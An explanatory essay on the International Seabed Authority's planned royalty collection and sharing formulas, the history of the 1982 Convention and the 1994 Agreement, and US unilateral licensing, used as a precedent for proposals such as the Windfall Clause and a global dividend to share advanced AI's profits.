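# The International Seabed Authority's royalty sharing as a precedent for distributing AI rents

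## What would it mean to share AI's gains as seabed royalties?

The International Seabed Authority is a treaty body in Kingston, Jamaica, that licenses and regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. It also has a financial role that few international bodies have. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that created it, the Authority is to charge companies for what they take once commercial mining begins and share the money among states, including those with no coast and no mining industry.

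Some writers on AI policy have proposed arrangements that look similar. They think advanced AI could produce enormous gains, and that most of the money could end up with a few companies in a few countries. In the seabed version of their idea, an international body would collect a share of the exceptional income from AI and distribute it to all states, or to all people. So far the precedent is more a design than a practice, because the Authority has had no mining royalties to share. Mathlouthi noted in *The plume carries no flag* (2026) that, as of October 2026, the Authority had not yet adopted its rules for commercial mining (the exploitation regulations).

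### From Pardo's speech to the Authority

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a committee of the General Assembly that technology would soon open the deep ocean floor to mining and military use. He warned that without an agreement, the few countries with that technology would take the seabed for themselves. He asked states to treat the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind, put it under an international agency, and spend the proceeds mainly on developing poor countries.

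Much of this went into Part XI of the Convention, which calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, together with its minerals, the Area. Under the common heritage principle, no state may claim any of the Area, nobody may appropriate it, and whoever uses it must do so for everyone's benefit. Rights to the minerals belong to mankind as a whole (recent texts say "humankind"), and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022), the money should come as royalties and other payments from contractors, meaning the companies and state bodies that hold contracts with the Authority. The Convention obliges the Authority to share the benefits equitably, regardless of where a state is located.

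A seabed contractor pays royalties because it is taking minerals that already belong to everyone, and it needs the Authority's permission to take them. Most proposals for sharing AI's gains need another reason for a company to pay.

### Royalties, profit taxes and economic rent

People often use "royalty", "profit tax" and "economic rent" loosely, but the differences determine who pays and when. A royalty is a payment for extracting a resource, usually a percentage of the value extracted. A profit tax is a percentage of what is left after costs. Economic rent is only the income above what was needed to bring the resource, asset or product into use.

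A hypothetical mine sells $100 million of metal in a year and spends $80 million producing it, for a profit of $20 million. If its investors would have gone elsewhere for any return below $15 million, $5 million of that profit is economic rent. A 4% royalty on sales takes $4 million. A 25% profit tax takes $5 million, which happens to equal the rent. A 50% charge on rent alone takes $2.5 million and leaves the investors $2.5 million more than they needed. If the metal price then falls by a fifth, sales only just cover costs. The royalty still raises $3.2 million, but the profit tax and the rent charge raise nothing.

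The royalty is therefore the steadiest of the three and the easiest to check, but it can push a marginal mine into loss. In theory, a charge on rent should never stop a worthwhile project, but the collector has to know the company's true costs and the return its investors require, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate both.

A strict AI royalty would be a percentage of sales, such as subscriptions and paid access to models, so even companies that make no profit would owe it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) pointed to reports that some leading AI developers were operating at a loss. Those developers would have owed a royalty but not a profit tax. Hardly any of the proposals below are royalties in this sense. They draw on profits, shares in companies, or something close to rent. They resemble the seabed regime much more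 in sharing the money than in how they raise it.

### The Windfall Clause

In the best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI companies sign a binding contract, well in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits. They worried that economies of scale, the value of data and the low cost of serving one more customer could turn AI into what they called a natural global oligopoly, with most of the gains going to the shareholders of a few firms. They argued that nobody could rule this out, but did not claim it was likely.

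What a company owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The schedule works like income tax bands, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The table shows the illustrative rates that O'Keefe and colleagues offered as a proof of concept. It applies them to their example of a company earning $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy might be worth $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

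| Annual profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in that band | Owed on $5 trillion of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion |
| above 10% | 50% | not reached |

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the company's profits. These thresholds are very high. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of world output. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output. They found no company in history that would have reached the 20% band.

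The promise is cheap enough to sign because the thresholds are so high. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that $5 trillion and would then owe the same sum every year for ever, the expected cost, discounted at 10% a year, would be about $649 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. The legal argument also depends on the expected cost. Directors owe a duty to their company, but on this reading American courts should judge the commitment by its expected cost on the day of signing, as they do with stock options that later turn out to be worth billions. A company would therefore need to sign before it can see a windfall coming, while the expected cost is still low.

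A harder problem is that a signatory might struggle to raise money against rivals that had promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted this concern as valid and hoped to ease it by having companies give shares instead of cash. Another is that a company with profits on this scale might be powerful enough to evade the contract. Governments could tax the profits instead, but *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper with the same name as the 2020 report, argued that a voluntary clause requires persuading individual firms rather than a political majority, and that its money could cross borders, while most tax revenue stays at home. The 2020 report allowed that a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy should replace the clause. Such a tax would be much closer to the seabed model than the clause is.

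The report leaves open whether the money should be split equally among states, be divided by population, or go to poorer states first, a choice any such scheme faces. One of its three sketches is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

The closest thing to a working example was OpenAI's profit cap. The company's first outside investors could earn at most one hundred times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Because the cap measured returns against the money invested, it came closer to a charge on economic rent than the Windfall Clause does. By early 2025, Dennis and colleagues were citing reports that OpenAI planned to drop the cap to attract investors. In October 2025 the company completed a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares with no cap and left the nonprofit with a stake of about a quarter. Dennis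 and colleagues knew of no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure forced it to hand over profits above a threshold. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against shareholders' interests but does not make them give anything away. OpenAI's cap looks like an example of the timing problem, since the promise was easy to make in 2019 but became inconvenient once very large returns were imaginable.

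### Resources, access or money

Profit sharing is only one way to spread the gains. In a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean any effort to speed up other countries' access to what AI makes possible. They describe three routes.

Countries could receive the computing power, data, trained people and know-how needed to build AI. This would most help governments that want their own AI industry, but it would also spread technology with military uses. Countries could instead receive access to finished systems, through subsidies, lower prices or freely downloadable models. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest group of countries. The third option is to share the financial proceeds, and the seabed comparison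 applies to this one. Recipients can spend the money on chips, subscriptions or clinics, but it does less to make them independent. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the same report, warn that it may leave countries no more involved in AI development than before.

One objection is that none of this is necessary because AI spreads by itself. Prices for using leading models have fallen quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded free ones. That seems a fair argument against subsidising access. It is a weaker argument against sharing proceeds, because a model can reach every country while its profits stay where the shareholders are.

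Dennis and colleagues suggest that either companies or public bodies could distribute the proceeds. Companies could do so through a Windfall Clause or a much larger version of ordinary corporate giving, though they have little incentive to. The simplest public option is for a government to tax AI profits at home and raise its foreign aid budget, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Alternatively, AI developers and the leading AI states could pledge money to a multilateral fund that makes grants, or an intergovernmental group could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends across borders.

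The multilateral fund most resembles the Authority, but its funding would be very different. It would depend on pledges, whereas the Authority can charge companies for something they need from it. Within each country, the money could go to the government or to individuals. Paying governments raises concerns about corruption and political interference, while paying individuals means that an outside body decides how resources are distributed within the country.

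### A dividend for every person

In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, favours paying individuals through a global dividend. People everywhere would receive regular payments from something like a sovereign wealth fund that belongs to no single country. She has in mind a future in which AI does much of the work that people now depend on for income, and the countries hit hardest have the least tax revenue to help those affected. She thinks everyone has a claim, partly because AI draws on public data and accumulated human knowledge.

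She doubts that the original Windfall Clause could pay for this. She writes that "profits are pliable" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest them, and so put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. She proposes three alternatives. The first is public stakes in AI companies and their suppliers. The second is a levy on large firms that automate away much of their workforce, with AI providers making payment a condition of continued access. The third is national taxes on AI-driven gains or capital income, with part of the revenue going to an international fund. She acknowledges that each has a weakness. For example, stakes have to be bought early, before anyone knows where the value will end up, and the levy works only if AI companies act together.

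Yelizarova's working examples are local. Alaska pays each resident about $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law gives them a firmer entitlement. A global dividend would start far lower. If the $488 billion from the Windfall Clause example were divided equally among some ten billion people in 2060, each would get about $49 a year. Perhaps that is why she would begin with an income floor for the poorest communities and raise it over time.

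National schemes avoid this dilution by excluding most of the world. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large corporations contribute shares to a public fund that would pay every US citizen each year. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund is also national. Such plans can use a government's existing power to tax and to pay, which no global fund has. But they share AI's gains among the citizens of a country that already hosts the companies, which is the kind of outcome Pardo objected to. Yelizarova's plan differs less from the seabed model, but it would pay people directly, whereas the Authority's members are states.

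### Who has pointed to the seabed

All of these proposals resemble the seabed regime in some respect, but explicit borrowing from it is hard to find.

The clearest case appears in *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos's literature review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies. It reports that a writer named Nemitz modelled an AI regime on the institutions of the Law of the Sea Convention, including an international court to enforce the treaty. The review gives this one sentence, under the coordination of policy and regulation. By this account, Nemitz borrows the convention's institutions for making rules and settling disputes, but not its royalties.

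Maas and Villalobos have a separate category for institutions that distribute benefits, but they do not include the Authority in it. The common examples are Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. They also add some neglected candidates, including the information clearing-house of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources. The proposal in that category closest to royalty sharing is modeled on nuclear arms control. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader in AI could share its wealth with countries that are far behind, in return for their staying out of the race.

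Other writers draw on the same few precedents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares its proposed body for spreading access to AI with Gavi and the fuel bank. A footnote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the Nagoya Protocol as, crudely, a deal in which users pay for genetic resources. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) examines genetic resources and outer space, and concludes that international benefit sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power. The public precedents in the main text of the 2020 Windfall Clause report include Norway's oil fund and the contracts of American sports arenas, but not the Authority.

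The omission is oddest in the GovAI report, whose section on financial proceeds does not mention the treaty on deep-sea mining. In that section, Dennis and colleagues observe that it would be unusual to build large-scale international redistribution around a single technology or sector, and that doing so raises many unresolved legal and logistical questions. States negotiated over those questions for years for deep-sea mining and wrote their answers into the treaty.

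## How are seabed royalties meant to be collected and divided?

A company that wants to mine the Area needs a member state to sponsor it. Under Article 139 of the Convention, the sponsor must ensure that the company follows the rules. The company then submits a plan of work to the Authority, where a technical commission reviews it. If the Council, an elected group of 36 member states, approves the plan, the company receives a contract. Once the company produces metal, it pays the Authority, which covers its own costs and a few other claims and then shares out the rest.

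Article 140 creates the duty to share, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who do not yet govern themselves. The duty covers "financial and other economic benefits", and the Authority can use "any appropriate mechanism" to share them. The article sets no formula and does not require payment in cash.

### What a contractor pays

Annex III, Article 13 of the Convention set the rates. A contractor owed at least $1 million a year from the start of its contract, and once production began, it chose between two payment schemes.

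| | Royalty only | Royalty plus profit share |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty, early years | 5% of the value of the processed metal, for ten years | 2%, until the contractor recovers its development costs |
| Royalty, later years | 12% | 4%, with relief in years of low returns |
| Share of mining profit, early years | none | 35% to 50%, rising with the return on investment |
| Share of mining profit, later years | none | 40% to 70%, rising with the return on investment |

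A contractor that sells $1 billion of metal in an early year and makes no profit owes $50 million under the royalty-only scheme and $20 million under the mixed scheme. If it instead makes $200 million from mining on the same sales, at a return on investment below 10%, it still owes $50 million under the royalty-only scheme but $90 million under the mixed scheme. Under the mixed scheme, the Authority shares the risk of a price fall in exchange for more of the gain in a good year. The scheme's top rates come close to a charge on economic rent.

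The mixed scheme is also much harder to police, because the Authority has to check the contractor's costs and decide how much of the profit came from mining. A company that mines, ships and smelts could shift profit to its smelter by underpricing its raw ore. Article 13 partly guarded against this by counting at least 25% of such a company's net proceeds as mining income.

The 1994 Agreement, which states negotiated to win over industrial countries, cancelled these rates before any contractor had paid them. Section 8 of its annex replaces them with principles. The system must be fair to both the contractor and the Authority and simple to run. Its rates must fall within the range for mining the same or similar minerals on land, so that seabed miners get neither an artificial advantage nor a disadvantage. The section suggests a royalty, alone or combined with a profit share. Contractors now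 owe the annual fee only once commercial production starts. The Authority may revise the system, but a change binds existing contractors only if they accept it, so the first contracts could lock in low rates for a long time.

Seabed royalties are hard to compare with royalties on land because a mine on land usually pays corporate tax as well, while a seabed contractor may pay full tax to its sponsoring state or almost none. Negotiators have been working on an "equalisation measure" that would charge more to contractors that pay little tax to their sponsoring states.

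The royalty under discussion has mostly been a percentage of metal value that starts low and rises after the first few years. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled 2% for five years and 6% after that. In another version, the later rate would move with metal prices, so the Authority would collect more when prices are high without having to audit costs. None of these rates is final while the exploitation regulations remain a draft.

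Southern Fried Science's *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting* links the competing proposals to national interests. States that expect to mine want different terms from states that want to protect mines on land or only collect a royalty. Contractors have also had a say, and the Belgian contractor Global Sea Mineral Resources was on the steering committee for the International Seabed Authority's *Deep Seabed Mining Payment Regime Workshop* (2016).

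### The Enterprise

The Convention also gave the Authority a way to earn its own mining profits, through a planned mining company called the Enterprise. In the original scheme, an applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value, and the Authority would reserve one half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The Enterprise would keep some of its net income as reserves and transfer the rest to the Authority.

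Owning a mine earns more than a royalty when the mine does well, but the owner has to put up capital and can lose it. The Convention required member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The 1994 Agreement removed that obligation and required the Enterprise to begin through joint ventures, so it now needs a partner willing to supply most of the money and technology.

The Enterprise is still very small. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) recommended $794,500 for it for 2027 and 2028 together, less than 3% of the Authority's budget. The Council discussed a report by the Enterprise's interim director-general in July 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026* (2026) reports that delegates treated it as part of the wider problem of getting developing countries into seabed mining on fair terms.

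### What comes off first, and who decides

Under Article 173, royalties must first cover the Authority's administrative expenses. Members now pay these through annual contributions, which mining income would gradually replace. The 1994 Agreement then requires an economic assistance fund for developing countries whose own mines suffer serious harm from seabed competition. The Convention also allows the Authority to put money into the Enterprise. Only the remainder is available for sharing under Article 140.

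Three of the Authority's bodies help set the rules for dividing royalties. The fifteen-member Finance Committee makes recommendations. The Council takes these into account and proposes rules by consensus, so any one Council member can block them. The Assembly, which includes all the Authority's members (172 by mid-2026; Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026), approves the rules or sends them back. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore regards agreed sharing rules and the exploitation regulations as preconditions for mining.

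It is not settled who should receive the money. Article 140 refers to states in general, which could include countries that never joined the Convention. In the International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021), the Finance Committee worried that these countries would free-ride on members that had funded the Authority for decades, and it did its calculations for members only. It also found no practical way to get money to peoples without self-government, because they have no seat at the Authority.

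### Three formulas

The Committee developed three formulas between 2019 and 2020. Each starts from population, on the reasoning that every person has an equal claim to the common heritage, and then adjusts for income.

Let P be a country's share of the members' total population, and g its income per head. Its income weight is

w = (average income per head of all members ÷ g)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how strongly the formula favours poor countries. At η = 0, income makes no difference. At η = 1, the value the Committee used, a country with half the average income gets a weight of 2.

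The original formula multiplies population by this weight and divides by the total for all countries:

S = wP ÷ Σ(wP)

S is the country's share of the money. The formula comes closest to paying everyone equally, with extra for people in poorer countries, and it gives India a large share.

A capped version adds a floor and a ceiling to the same calculation. If these matched the limits on members' budget contributions at the time, no country would get less than 0.01% or more than 16.31%, and the shares in between would adjust to keep the total at 100%. The limits raise the smallest states' shares and lower the largest recipient's, but population remains the main factor in the division.

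The geometric mean formula takes a square root before dividing:

S = √(wP) ÷ Σ√(wP)

A country whose weighted population is a hundred times another's now gets only ten times as much. Population and income still affect each state's share, but the shares differ less.

| Country | Share of population | Income per head | Original formula | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 27.72% | 7.23% |
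| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 5.90% | 3.34% |
| DR Congo | 1.25% | $500 | about 6.5% | 3.50% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01% | $5,475 | under 0.001% | 0.0125% |

(The Committee's report prints 0.10% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo under the original formula. This looks like a misprint, since the report's own inputs give about 6.5%.)

The Committee tested the results with standard measures of inequality and social welfare, and the geometric mean scored best by a small margin. However, a formula that shares money more equally between states can share it less equally between people. If the Authority had $500 million to share, the geometric mean would give Tuvalu $62,500, or about $6 for each of its roughly ten thousand people. India would get $36 million, or less than three cents per person, although its income per head is about a third of Tuvalu's.

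Raising η does not solve this. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2020) examined the effect of setting η to 2, and the Committee later concluded that a higher value makes the distribution less equitable overall. The table suggests that this is because, at η = 2, the original formula would give Somalia more than three times as much as India, which has over ninety times as many people.

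### Compensation for unequal opportunity

In April 2025 the economist Dale Squires offered the Finance Committee a different justification for unequal shares. Every country has a claim to the Area, but only a few have the money and technology to mine it. He argued that royalties should partly compensate countries for disadvantages outside their control, but not for the results of their own choices. This gives poorer countries a claim based on fairness among co-owners, whereas ordinary aid depends on the donor's generosity. It is hard to tell, though, how much of a country's poverty comes from circumstances it did not choose.

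The resulting formula is another geometric mean, this time of population share, an index of structural vulnerability and a weight for unequal opportunity. In February 2026, Bombaka and Tippet applied it country by country in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study commissioned by Greenpeace International, which campaigns against deep-sea mining.

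They estimated the opportunity weight by training a statistical model to predict national income from circumstances such as life expectancy, schooling and access to electricity, then dividing each country's predicted income by the world average. This appears to be backwards, because countries with better circumstances have higher predicted incomes and so get a larger weight and more compensation. In the published table, Algeria receives 1.2% of the money and Uganda 0.7%, although Uganda is poorer and has slightly more people. The country figures below therefore need some caution, but the problem does not affect the total available.

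### From metal sales to thirteen cents

Bombaka and Tippet imagine six mines in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Three open in 2028 and three in 2031. All pay the MIT model's royalty of 2% for about five years and 6% afterwards. The Authority keeps $13 million a year for administration, puts a quarter of the royalties into the economic assistance fund, and gives nothing to the Enterprise. Their example of a typical African country is Zambia, which has a share of 0.4% and about 21 million people.

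| Per year, in 2018 dollars | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal sales | $5,550 million | $12,600 million | $16,050 million |
| Royalties | $111 million | $504 million | $963 million |
| Less administration | $13 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| Less economic assistance | $27.75 million | $126 million | $240.75 million |
| Left for sharing | $70.25 million | $365 million | $709.25 million |
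| Zambia's share | $281,000 | $1.46 million | $2.84 million |
| Per Zambian | about 1 cent | about 7 cents | about 13 cents |

Even the figure in the last column is only 0.014% of Zambia's current GDP. The Marshall Islands would get $11,000 a year in the first period, whereas foreign tuna fleets have paid it about $31 million a year for access to its waters.

Although the study was written for Greenpeace, several of its assumptions are optimistic. It triples revenue estimates for two mines from a 2023 paper by Wilde and colleagues. It doesn't allow for extra metal pushing prices down, even though Wilde and colleagues expected two mines alone to put pressure on manganese prices. Its assumed 2028 start looks very early for an industry that still has no mining rules. Its administration figure, about $16.6 million in 2025 dollars, is probably low, since the Finance Committee has already recommended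 just over $15 million a year for 2027 and 2028, before there are any mines to inspect.

The study's claim that companies would keep between 94% and 98% of revenue is less useful. It shows how small the royalty is relative to gross sales, but not how the parties divide the economic rent, because the companies still have to pay for ships, equipment, fuel and processing out of that revenue. Bombaka and Tippet acknowledge this and do not estimate profits.

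The Authority's own 2021 figures use a notional $500 million, which falls between the last two columns of the table and is not a forecast. From that sum, the Committee's geometric mean formula would give Somalia about $16 million a year, while Bombaka and Tippet's shares would give it $1.7 million, so the choice of formula can change a country's payment ninefold. Even the larger amount is less than a dollar per Somali, and it would have to come out of other countries' shares.

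The deductions may matter more to Zambia than the formula. Zambia exports copper, one of the metals in seabed nodules, and could try to claim from the economic assistance fund. In the final period, that fund would receive about 85 times Zambia's share of the royalties each year.

### The Common Heritage Fund

The Finance Committee had already warned in its 2021 report that direct payments could be small enough to dissipate the benefits of the common heritage, even with $500 million to distribute. It called this "a major drawback" and suggested keeping some or all of the money together in a seabed sustainability fund. The proposed fund is now called the Common Heritage Fund and would pay for things like deep-sea research and training.

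Knowledge about the deep sea is a public good, so one country can use it without leaving less for others. Existing institutions spend very little on the Area. A fund can also save in good years and spend in bad ones, and it can invest for people who will be born after the minerals are gone. The Authority can do none of this by sending each government a small cheque every year.

The main objection is that research may benefit everyone, but not equally. The Committee itself doubted that a fund could redistribute as much as direct payments, and there was some concern that it might not fully meet Article 140's duty to consider developing countries in particular. Bombaka and Tippet add that a fund would turn states from co-owners into applicants. Countries with laboratories and experienced grant writers would be best placed to win projects. Some of the money might also go to surveys and monitoring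 that mining companies need anyway, in effect subsidizing them indirectly.

The point about applications seems the most serious, because the countries least able to write a proposal are often the ones Article 140 favours. Reserved places or help with applications could reduce the problem. The 2021 report also suggested a mixed system, in which the Council could decide each year how much to put in the fund and leave the rest for direct payment.

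Drafting has gone further on the fund than on payments to states. Draft financial regulations from 2024 provide for a management board, a scientific committee and an audit body. In July 2026 the Finance Committee considered *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report by Cooper that proposes separate funding windows and a phased start. The Committee agreed to base its further work on the 2024 draft. It was still discussing whether the fund should distribute money directly or indirectly, and what conditions recipient states should meet. When the Committee's report came up later that month, Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded, among other points, a need to keep considering the full range of alternatives to the fund.

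## Why has no seabed royalty been shared yet?

The Authority has had no royalties to share under any of these formulas, because no company has yet mined the Area commercially. There are four obvious explanations. Seabed mining may never have looked profitable enough. The United States, probably the country best equipped to do it, stayed outside the treaty. Many governments feared damage to the deep ocean. And states have not agreed on how to share the money. Each explanation is partly true, but they apply to different decades.

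### The 1982 bargain and America's own law

The United States at first supported the common heritage principle. In 1970 it voted for the General Assembly resolution that applied the principle to seabed minerals, expecting a later treaty to define the principle. Congress restated that expectation in the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980), passed during the treaty negotiations. The act created a temporary licensing system for American companies. It also set out the legal position behind today's American licensing, that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and the United States can therefore license its own companies to mine without claiming to own the seabed.

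The finished Convention gave those companies much less freedom. Besides paying royalties, a contractor might have to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise, its future competitor. A ceiling on seabed production would also protect mines on land. The Reagan administration objected to the technology sales and the ceiling, and to having too little influence over the Authority's decisions. It also objected that national liberation movements could have received funding as peoples without self-government. In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the Convention and four, including the United States, voted against it.

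*A New Liability Frontier* (Smajic and Neves da Luz, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) describes benefit sharing as the primary source of American resistance to Part XI. That explanation seems too simple for 1982. The objections to technology transfer and voting would have applied even if the royalty had been zero, and Congress had set up its own fund for sharing seabed revenue only two years earlier.

The money for that fund was to come from a small tax. The Senate Finance Committee's *Title V of the Deep Seabed Mineral Resources Act*, a report on the 1979 bill, put the rate at 3.75% of an assumed value set at 20% of the metal's market value, or 0.75% of market value. A company selling $1 billion of metal would have owed $7.5 million, compared with $50 million in the early years of the Convention's royalty-only scheme. If the United States ratified a seabed treaty within ten years, the fund would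 pay the country's contributions to international revenue sharing. Otherwise, Congress could decide what to do with the money.

The fund almost certainly never received any money. The act did not allow commercial mining before 1988, and the tax was to last only ten years, so it could have raised money for only about two and a half years. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles licensing, has never issued a commercial mining permit, according to the law firm analysis in JD Supra's *A New Era for Deep Sea Mining*. Congress repealed the tax in 1997, so a company that mined under an American permit today would owe the fund nothing, although the fund still exists in the U.S. Code's title on *Mineral Lands and Mining*.

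### What industrial states won in 1994

Other industrial countries also stayed out of the Convention at first. Several, including Britain, West Germany and Japan, passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed with the United States to respect one another's licences. Without these countries, the Authority would have had few companies to license and few rich members to pay its bills. States therefore rewrote much of Part XI in the 1994 Agreement, just before the Convention took effect that November. They dropped members' duty to finance the Enterprise and changed the rules on technology, production and voting.

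| | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must offer their technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms if it cannot buy an equivalent elsewhere | No compulsory sale; the Enterprise uses the open market or joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in world nickel demand | No ceiling; trade rules on subsidies apply |
| Council voting | Two-thirds or three-quarters majority on most important questions | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds, unless a majority in one of the Council's interest groups objects |

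One of those interest groups has four members, all large consumers or importers of the metals, so three of them can block a decision. The 1994 Agreement reserved a place in this group for the country with the largest economy, which meant the United States if it joined. It also gave the five largest contributors to the budget seats on the Finance Committee until the Authority can cover its own expenses. That committee decides important questions by consensus. The Agreement kept the duty to share benefits but gave the richest members more control over how it would work.

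The United States signed the 1994 Agreement and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998, but never ratified the Convention. President Clinton sought but did not get the two-thirds Senate majority that ratification required. The other countries in the licensing arrangement did join, as Derrig (2026) recounts in *International considerations related to DSHMRA*, a presentation on the American act. The concessions thus won over nearly every industrial country, but not the United States, which had pressed hardest for them.

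### The two-year rule

One of the 1994 concessions was meant to stop members from stalling. A state whose company intends to mine can request the exploitation regulations, and the Council then has two years to complete them. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, the Council must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan, using the Convention and any rules it has adopted provisionally. States disagree about whether this requires the Council to approve the plan.

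Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used the rule in 2021 while sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company (TMC). According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), this gave the Authority until summer 2023 to produce its regulations. The Authority missed the deadline, but this had little immediate effect because NORI had not applied to mine, so the Council had no plan to approve.

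Three years later the regulations were still unfinished. The Council met from 13 to 24 July 2026, and Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported another delay. The Council adopts such rules by consensus, so a minority can delay them. By December 2025 about 40 countries supported a moratorium on deep-sea mining, according to Mining.com's *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. That is equivalent to nearly a quarter of the Authority's membership. These countries cite gaps in the rules and uncertainty about environmental damage. In mining trials, scientists have found steep declines in the number and diversity of seabed animals.

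### Can mining begin before the sharing rules exist?

Finishing the exploitation regulations might not be enough for the Authority to approve mining. The legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue, in the same Mining.com article, that it cannot lawfully do so until it also has rules for sharing the benefits. The Convention requires the Assembly to approve these rules separately. The Council can apply exploitation regulations provisionally while it waits for the Assembly to approve them, but it cannot do the same with the sharing rules. Jaeckel and van Doorn also argue that the Convention allows mining only for the benefit of humankind as a whole, and that states cannot judge whether a mine meets that test without knowing who will benefit and how.

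Mining companies and some states disagree, saying that the exploitation regulations would clear the way for mining. Their best argument is probably the two-year rule, which sets out what the Council should do with an application even when the exploitation regulations are missing, and does not mention sharing rules. They also have a practical argument, because a mine would pay its first royalties some years after approval, and the Authority could hold the money until members agreed on how to divide it.

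That would protect the money, but it would not fully answer Jaeckel and van Doorn's objection. Members would still be approving irreversible damage to the common heritage in return for benefits they had not yet defined. Once mining began, the countries that want it would also have less reason to compromise on sharing. African states have repeatedly said that mining should go ahead only if it demonstrably brings shared benefits. No court has ruled on whether mining can be approved without sharing rules, but such an approval would invite a legal challenge.

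### The American route around the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump revived the 1980 act. The White House's executive order *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025) told officials to speed up exploration licences and commercial mining permits for areas beyond national jurisdiction. It also gave several departments 60 days to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism for such mining was feasible. The order did not propose a rate, name any recipients or commit the United States to sharing anything.

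The request looks odd in an order about bypassing the Authority. Derrig traces it to the American position in the 1980s, when the government accepted that seabed minerals were common heritage but rejected the Convention's account of what that required. The United States could then claim to meet the principle through its own scheme. Smajic and Neves da Luz think this could work legally, either through an American scheme or through cooperation with the Authority on a fund for all states. In their view, keeping all the proceeds would breach customary international law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. They concede that this obligation would be hard to enforce.

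Many members go further and argue that customary law already gives the Authority exclusive control of mining in the Area. The United States probably sees itself as a persistent objector, a country exempt from a customary rule because it has consistently opposed it. Its critics reply that it signed the 1994 Agreement and took part in the Authority's work for decades. Derrig finds the American case weak but doubts that a dispute between states will bring it before an international court, because the United States no longer accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

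TMC had planned to apply to the Authority for a mining contract in June 2025. Instead, on 29 April, five days after the executive order, its American subsidiary applied to NOAA for a commercial permit. In January 2026 NOAA revised its rules to combine the reviews for exploration and mining, and in March the company submitted a joint application for part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In an August notice, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), NOAA found that the application contained all the required information and announced a public hearing for 13 October. In November TMC said it expected a decision by mid-December, as reported in Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

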